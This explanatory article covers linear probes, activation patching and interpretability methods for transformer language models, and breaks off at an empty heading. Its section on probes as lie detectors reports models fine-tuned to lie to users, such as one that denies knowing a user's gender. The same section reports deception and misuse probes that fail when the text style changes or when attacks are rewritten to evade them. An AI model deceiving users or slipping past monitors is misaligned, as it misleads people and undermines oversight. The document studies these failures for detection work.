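# Linear probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders, and how well they transfer to new model architectures

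## What transformer activations are and what is asked of them

Linear probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders are techniques for studying the internal workings of neural networks, mainly large language models. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. All three work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for a given input. The place where an activation is computed, such as a particular layer and position in the text, is called its site. Researchers developed these techniques mostly on the transformer architecture. A growing number of models depart from that design, and a technique can run on them without an error message and still produce wrong results.

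### From text to prediction

Given a text, a transformer language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token in the text into a vector, and a series of layers then alters that vector. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

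Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and at every position each head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with each position's key, scales the results and applies a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights set how much of each position's value the head copies over. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

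The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix that returns it to its original length. In the original transformer, the function was the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. People usually call the entries of the longer vector the transformer's neurons.

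Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Write hₗ for the vectors after layer l, and leave out the normalisation steps that rescale them on the way. Then

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

The vector at any point is the token's embedding plus every update so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and this view of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name the additive flow as one of the main reasons transformers lend themselves to this kind of analysis. An analyst can split the sum into the contributions of single components. Since every layer adds to the same vector, activations from different layers also have the same number of dimensions, which makes them easier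 to compare.

The last step uses the output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by this matrix gives one score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To generate text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the computation again.

### Present, used, and made of what

Suppose a model reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and an analyst records the residual stream vector at the last token, halfway through the model's layers. The analyst can use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, to test whether the vector contains the information that the city is Paris. Activation patching puts an activation from one run into another, to test whether changing that information changes the model's answer. A sparse autoencoder proposes which separate pieces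 of information add up to the vector, by rebuilding activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

Barez and colleagues point out that an activation may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe would find this information, but changing it would not affect the model's output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish forming a representation from using it, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

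*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades the claims more finely. The weakest is that some decoder predicts the property better than a guess made without the activation. A stronger claim is that a decoder of a stated kind recovers the property accurately. Next come the claims that one has found the directions along which the model stores its information, or that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing the model's behaviour. Still more demanding are the claims that intervening on the information changes behaviour through the proposed pathway, and that the whole account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. For example, a reconstruction can preserve the output and still misdescribe how the model arrived at it.

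### The logit lens

One kind of presence is cheap to check. The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's own output matrix to it, as if the computation stopped there:

logitsₗ = W_U hₗ

The result is a ranking of tokens, obtained without any training. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" might rank very low in the early layers, enter the top twenty in the middle layers and rank first near the end. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern, with diffuse predictions in the early layers that narrow towards the final output.

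The logit lens is based on the assumption that an intermediate vector already has the format that the output matrix is built to read, which isn't guaranteed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions on the openly available models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, a feature may take a different form in different layers. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a matrix and offset trained to make the reading match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Because of this training, it may skip the intermediate steps that an analyst wanted to see, and according to Barez and colleagues it does this more than the logit lens.

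Both lenses show what can be decoded from an activation, but they don't test whether the model uses it. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, comes closer to testing use. It measures how a small change in the intermediate activation alters the final one, averaged over many prompts, and decodes through that relation. Its range is also limited, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 its readings were most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

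### Features as directions

Probes search for directions in the space of activations, and the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are directions as well. This makes sense only if directions are the right thing to look for. The assumption that they are is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a feature is, roughly, a property of the input such as "this text is in French". Each feature i has a direction fᵢ, and an activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by the strength xᵢ of its feature:

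h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from their strengths to the vector has to be linear.

It is reasonable to expect features to lie along directions, at least roughly, because most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. In a famous early example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". It is unclear how far this pattern extends. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, scored 75% on tests of such analogies but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

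Under the strong form of the hypothesis, *all* features are directions, so one solid counterexample would refute it. Lee and colleagues list several. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear map can find the plane containing that circle, but the models don't represent the day as a single number along one direction. Some models place numbers on a spiral when they add, and a GRU, an older recurrent design, encodes token position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, while granting that directions approximate some features well.

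The weak form, which says that *some* features are directions, has the opposite problem. No counterexample can refute it, because the feature in question may not be one of the "some". An apparent failure may also come from a badly chosen feature. For example, researchers trained linear probes on a small GPT model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when the pieces were labelled "black" and "white", but 99% when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". The first result alone would have looked like good evidence that the model represented the board non-linearly.

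Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, one site, one feature and one dataset, with a tolerance for error fixed in advance. An experiment can refute such a claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. If that is right, there is no general finding that "language models represent things linearly" to carry over to a new architecture, and each specific claim needs testing again.

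### More features than dimensions

A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold only 1,600 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra properties by using directions that overlap a little. Many such directions are available, because in high-dimensional spaces the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, so a reading taken along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Features seldom interfere if they are sparse, meaning that each is off on most inputs.

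Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks.

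A smaller case will do for seeing how the techniques behave. Take three features and two dimensions, with the directions

f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each has length 1, and they stand 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If every feature is either on, with strength 1, or off, there are eight possible inputs:

| Features on | Activation |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
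| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1/2, √3/2) |
| 3 | (−1/2, −√3/2) |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) |
| 1 and 3 | (1/2, −√3/2) |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) |

Shi and colleagues use the same triangle to show how much a decoder can recover. The decoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies a ReLU. If only feature 1 is on, the dot products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the decoder recovers the feature exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both on, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the decoder recovers the correct features at half their strength.

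With all three on, the directions cancel:

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = (1 − 1/2 − 1/2, 0 + √3/2 − √3/2) = (0, 0)

This is the same vector as when no features are on. A larger decoder or more training data cannot help, because no method that reads this activation can tell the two inputs apart. The loss may be trivial for the network, since if each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are on together once in a million inputs. But an analyst who writes test inputs with all three on will meet the collision every time.

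Superposition also means that a low score for a linear probe does not show that the information is absent. Suppose a model stores two features in a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes between storing features as a sum of directions and making them linearly accessible, since a model may do the first without the second.

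The usual evidence for superposition is weaker than it looks. Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Overlapping feature directions would produce such neurons, but so would two perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in training when the layer has spare capacity. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions themselves, which must overlap, and require that one decoder recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The claim would be refuted for a given set of features if their directions were perpendicular or if no single decoder could recover them all to that accuracy.

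Researchers can check for superposition in a toy network because they chose its features. Nobody has the true list of features for a real language model, so researchers cannot directly count its features and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis.

### Why the architecture matters

In an ordinary transformer, each layer runs once per token and adds its output to the residual stream at a definite position, so an analyst knows where to find a given activation. Newer models change where information is stored and how often a layer runs. A state-space model carries information about earlier tokens forward in a recurrent state, and a looped transformer passes a vector through the same block several times. In such models, "the activation at layer 12" may refer to several vectors or to none.

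## What a linear probe can read from an activation

To test an activation for a yes-or-no property, such as whether the text is in French, a linear probe computes

y = sigmoid(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a single number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so y can serve as the estimated probability that the property is present. The vector w picks out a direction, and w·x measures how far the activation extends along it. The number b sets the threshold, since y is above 1/2 exactly when w·x is above −b.

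### Fitting the probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts and records the activation at one site for each. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, while the model stays fixed. The loss is −log y for an example with the property and −log(1 − y) for one without. The researcher scores the probe on texts that weren't used in training, because w contains several thousand numbers, enough to memorise a small training set.

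In the earlier example, where three features share two dimensions, a probe for feature 1 can use w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.25, so b = −0.25. This probe uses only the first coordinate, which is 1 when feature 1 is on alone and 1/2 when one other feature is also on. When feature 1 is off, the coordinate is 0, −1/2 or −1. The probe is therefore right on seven of the eight inputs. It misses feature 1 only when all three features are on, because their directions cancel and the coordinate is 0.

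A simpler way to find w, without an optimiser, is to take the average of the activations that have the property and subtract the average of those that don't. In the toy example, if all eight inputs are equally common, the averages are (1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 0), and their difference is (1, 0), the direction used above. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this difference-of-means probe to a model that controls a robot. It subtracts the average activation of successful episodes from that of failed ones, scales the result to length 1, and scores each new activation by its projection onto that vector.

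Researchers also have to choose which layer and tokens to probe. They often train a separate probe at every layer and compare the scores. For a property of a whole text, the probe may use the last token's activation or the average activation over all tokens, and this choice matters a great deal in long texts.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes on convolutional networks that classify images, so the technique came to transformers from another architecture. Language researchers had trained similar classifiers on activations since 2015, according to the history by Barez and colleagues. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of probes predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the layers that feed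 it, but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use.

Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% as the input passed through layers with random weights. So a good probe score doesn't show that the network learned to represent the property.

### Accuracy that comes from the probe

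A probe has trainable weights of its own, and with enough of them it can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to assign each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is of no help here, so the probe has to memorise the tags word by word. The measure is

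selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, and the gap between them, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on real tags are poor evidence about ELMo, because the same probe can memorise random tags almost as well. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with a score of 97.2% on real tags.

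Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

The control has a weakness. The random tags depend on the word, and the activation contains information about the word, so a high control score may come partly from the activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. That score made the method look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

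Newer controls test for a specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat their controls in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

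### Removing what the probe found

The central objection to probing is that the information a probe decodes may play no part in what the model does, and none of these controls rules that out. The same problem arises in studies of the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

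Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information and watching the model's behaviour. They train a linear classifier for the property and project the activations so that this classifier has nothing left to read. For a single direction w of length 1, the projection is

x′ = x − (w·x)w

In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), researchers train a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, remove the directions it uses, and repeat on the altered activations until no linear classifier does appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, and by more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, this counts as evidence that the model used the property.

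They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94% when the words were visible in the input. The values in the table are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
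|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can easily find where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it only in earlier layers. When they masked the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Without masking, removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by only 4.

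The top row is much harder to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them. With masked words, targeted and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.67%, so the result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

Removal can also mislead when it takes out very little. In the toy example, ablating the direction (1, 0) sets the first coordinate to zero. This removes all trace of feature 1, because the second coordinate is the same whether or not feature 1 is on. But it also changes the activation for features 2 and 3 together from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). A network that needs to detect when features 2 and 3 are both on would now fail, and a researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the network had been using feature 1.

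Newer methods are designed to limit this damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that INLP can remove more than the target property, and that mean projection and LEACE pass control tests that INLP fails. Mean projection removes the directions between class averages. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property. Even that change can affect another feature if the feature's direction overlaps with the property's.

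The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't use a property when it does. This can happen when the model stores the property along several directions, because ablating one leaves the others and the behaviour hardly changes. Later layers may also restore information an earlier layer lost, as *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) notes in a study of how translation models process idioms. Hu and colleagues point to a related effect in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies across inputs.

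In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observed a mismatch between what a probe can read and what a model uses. They had language models find paths through small tree diagrams, and trained linear probes to recover each node's depth and the distance between two nodes. The probes used the ten directions along which the activations varied most. Allowing more directions made the probes more accurate, but ablating the directions they found did less damage to the models' answers. Some of the directions that help a probe evidently have little effect on the model's answers. On school mathematics problems, ablating the directions for distance lowered a chat model's accuracy by 33.77 points, compared with 6.23 for random directions. For a reasoning model, the drops were only 5.49 and 2.75 points.

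### Probes as lie detectors

For some purposes, such as detecting lies, a probe can be useful even if it picks up a side effect of lying that the model doesn't use. Its usefulness then depends on how reliably it detects lies unlike those in its training data.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for strategic deception on pairs of prompts that elicit honest and deceptive answers. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

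In those experiments, the researchers told the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned models to conceal things, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that their denials were lies. One of these models assumed that every user was female and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On prompted lies, three detectors (two activation probes and a classifier that uses the model's output probabilities) reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. On trained lies, the two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50, about chance, and the third, a new probe trained on follow-up questions, fell to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favored it by including only models whose reasoning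 revealed the lie.

A probe can also get a perfect score by detecting something other than deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about history, and it separated lies from honest answers about geography and science with an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short direct question, so the probe may have learned the difference between the prompts, as *Rift* acknowledges.

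This can happen in the toy example. Suppose that in the training data features 1 and 2 are always on or off together, and feature 3 is always off. The difference of means is then (1/2, √3/2), and feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone each score 1/2 along this direction. The probe would do perfectly on test data of the same kind but could not tell the two features apart.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles absent from the training data. A single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80. Probes needed five or more dimensions to recover the signal consistently, so it would be a mistake to speak of a single deception direction in these models.

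### Probes in deployed models

AI companies now use probes to screen user requests because probes add almost nothing to the cost of running the model. A probe reads activations the model already computes, while having a second language model read every conversation could double the cost.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. They read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest version scores every token with a linear probe and takes the mean:

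f = (1/n)(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

One probe, trained on short prompts, averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. It missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. It does worse on long prompts because the average dilutes the high scores of a few tokens. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001.

One remedy is to keep a running average along the text and use its highest value. This caught nearly all the long attacks, but a long harmless text also has many more chances to trigger a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that uses attention to weight the tokens within each ten-token window, then takes the highest window score. It first passes each activation through a small MLP, so it is not a linear probe. The table compares error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average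 in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed long attacks | Missed jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 8.2 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, highest running average | 13.6 | 75.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
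| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

The selected probe's error is close to the language model's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When cases where the probe's score was inconclusive, roughly 8% of the total, were sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than either had alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe remains weak against people who adapt to it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

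*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which keeps the probe linear but gives it the activations of all layers at once. The probe checks both the question and the answer, token by token, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Training is difficult because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations may share a harmless opening and differ only later, and an ordinary loss would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the shared part. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest, and average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm.

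In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get around the combined system and found one serious vulnerability. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the larger classifiers did.

A monitor can score very well on stored data and still fail in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content, and that a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an agent less successful when its warnings lead to interventions.

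### Labels, a linear code and familiar data

A probe needs labels that correctly describe the model, and these can be hard to get. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is some other colour. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may only have learned to produce the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If the labels are wrong, a detector's results on these models are weak evidence of how well it detects deception.

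The property also has to be linearly separable. In the toy example, the activation determines whether exactly one feature is on, but no linear probe can detect this. The three activations for a single active feature have a mean of (0, 0), so any line with all three on one side also has (0, 0) on that side, and (0, 0) is the activation when none or all of the features are on. A non-linear probe would detect the property, but it would also have more capacity to memorise.

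Finally, the activations used to train a probe must resemble those it will be used on, which includes coming from a similar model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) kept probes fixed while the models under them changed. Most probes still worked after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, but fine-tuning often broke them. Usually the activations still contained the information, but the probe's old direction no longer lined up with it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) adds that checking whether a probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones misses most of the damaging updates. An update that raises every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but pushes harmless prompts over the old threshold. Measuring the false positive rate at that threshold on prompts known to be harmless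 detected most of the damage.

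## What activation patching shows about causes

Ablation deletes information, and the model's output may change because of the deletion itself as well as the missing information. Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the same model computed for a different input. By choosing that input, the researcher can control which piece of information changes and keep most of the rest fixed.

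### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the basic experiment as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the one from the clean run. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

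The usual measure is the logit difference between the two answers:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

The effect of the patch is the share of this difference that it restores:

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the share is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A share of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and a share of 1 means it restored the full preference for Paris. A negative share means it pushed the model further towards Rome.

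Researchers repeat the patched run for many sites to map where the difference between the two prompts matters. Some results are trivial. For example, patching the residual stream at the last token after the last layer always restores the output fully, because the next-token prediction is computed from that activation alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with the residual stream and then patching smaller parts, such as single attention heads or neurons.

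The choice of prompts determines what activation patching reveals. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre traces information about the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian traces information about the language, and asking for the country instead of the city traces information about which fact the model retrieves. A component that only represents that the answer should be a place computes the same thing for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so patching between those two prompts can't reveal it, however important it is.

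### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, often called denoising, tests whether the patched site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, often called noising, tests whether the site is necessary for it. The two tests can give opposite results.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if components A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two to be correct, corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B is still correct, while restoring A in the corrupted run repairs the behaviour.

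A site can also pass the sufficiency test when earlier components did most of the computation. In a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head copied. Corrupting one part at a time also shows that the completion depends on the head and the two word embeddings.

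*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, by default patches activations from the corrupted input into the run on the clean input. Reward models score answers during the training of other models. They are trained on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and each pair provides the two inputs for patching.

### A readout that uses one feature

The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows how patching and ablation can differ. Suppose a later layer computes

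y = ReLU(x·f₂)

where x is the activation and f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) is the direction of feature 2. If only feature 2 is on, x·f₂ = 1 and y = 1. If only feature 1 is on, x·f₂ = −1/2 and y = 0. Patching the activation from the first run into the second lifts y from 0 to 1. This correctly shows that y depends on the activation at this site. It doesn't show which direction matters, because the patch replaced the whole vector.

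Ablating a single direction is misleading here, although it seems more precise. With features 1 and 2 both on, x = (1/2, √3/2) and y = 1/2. Ablating the direction of feature 1 sets the first coordinate of x to zero and raises y to 3/4. A researcher could conclude that the readout uses feature 1, although the readout's weights are exactly the direction of feature 2.

The change comes from the overlap between the directions. Feature 1 contributes −1/2 to x·f₂ through interference, so turning it off would raise y from 1/2 to 1. But f₂ also extends along the ablated direction, and removing that part lowers y by 1/4, so ablation gives 3/4. Patching in the activation from a run with only feature 2 on gives the correct value of 1. The interference is a real effect of feature 1 on the output, but ablation measures only half of it.

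### Single paths and gradient estimates

An ordinary patch affects everything computed after it. If patching head A changes the model's output, A may have acted directly or through a later head B. Path patching separates these cases by sending the new activation only along chosen paths. To measure A's direct effect, researchers hold all other attention heads at their original values, so A's new activation can reach the model's output only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

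Patching every site also takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so testing all heads one by one takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted)·g

Here a is the activation at the site, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each entry of a in the corrupted run. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which is how training computes gradients, give estimates for all sites at once. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest such approximations for large models.

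The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the two activations, which it doesn't in the toy readout. With feature 1 on, x·f₂ is negative, where the ReLU is flat, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect of patching in feature 2's activation is 0. The true effect is 1. When feature 2 is on and feature 1's activation is patched in, the estimate is (f₁ − f₂)·f₂ = −3/2, while the true effect is −1. Re-running the top-ranked sites with exact patches would reveal the exaggerated estimate but not the missed effect, because a site with an estimate of zero wouldn't be among them.

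### Tracing facts through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, recalls facts. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). The model gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. They then corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and the average fell to 8.47%.

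They then restored one clean residual stream vector at a time. As expected, vectors near the output had a strong effect. Unexpectedly, so did vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single vector recovered up to 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop. To separate the effects of MLPs and attention, they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

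Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of test questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

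Zhang and Nanda found that the sharpness of the map depended heavily on the noise. They repeated the tracing on 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The peak in the middle layers hardly stood out with replaced subjects, and was two to five times as high with noise. Restoring several layers together also sharpened the map. In the original noise setting, the joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

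Zhang and Nanda don't call the results with noise illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks they saw sharper peaks with replaced tokens than with noise. Still, the original experiment supports only the claim that a range of middle MLPs jointly helps to recall facts about the subject, not that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer.

### A circuit for indirect objects

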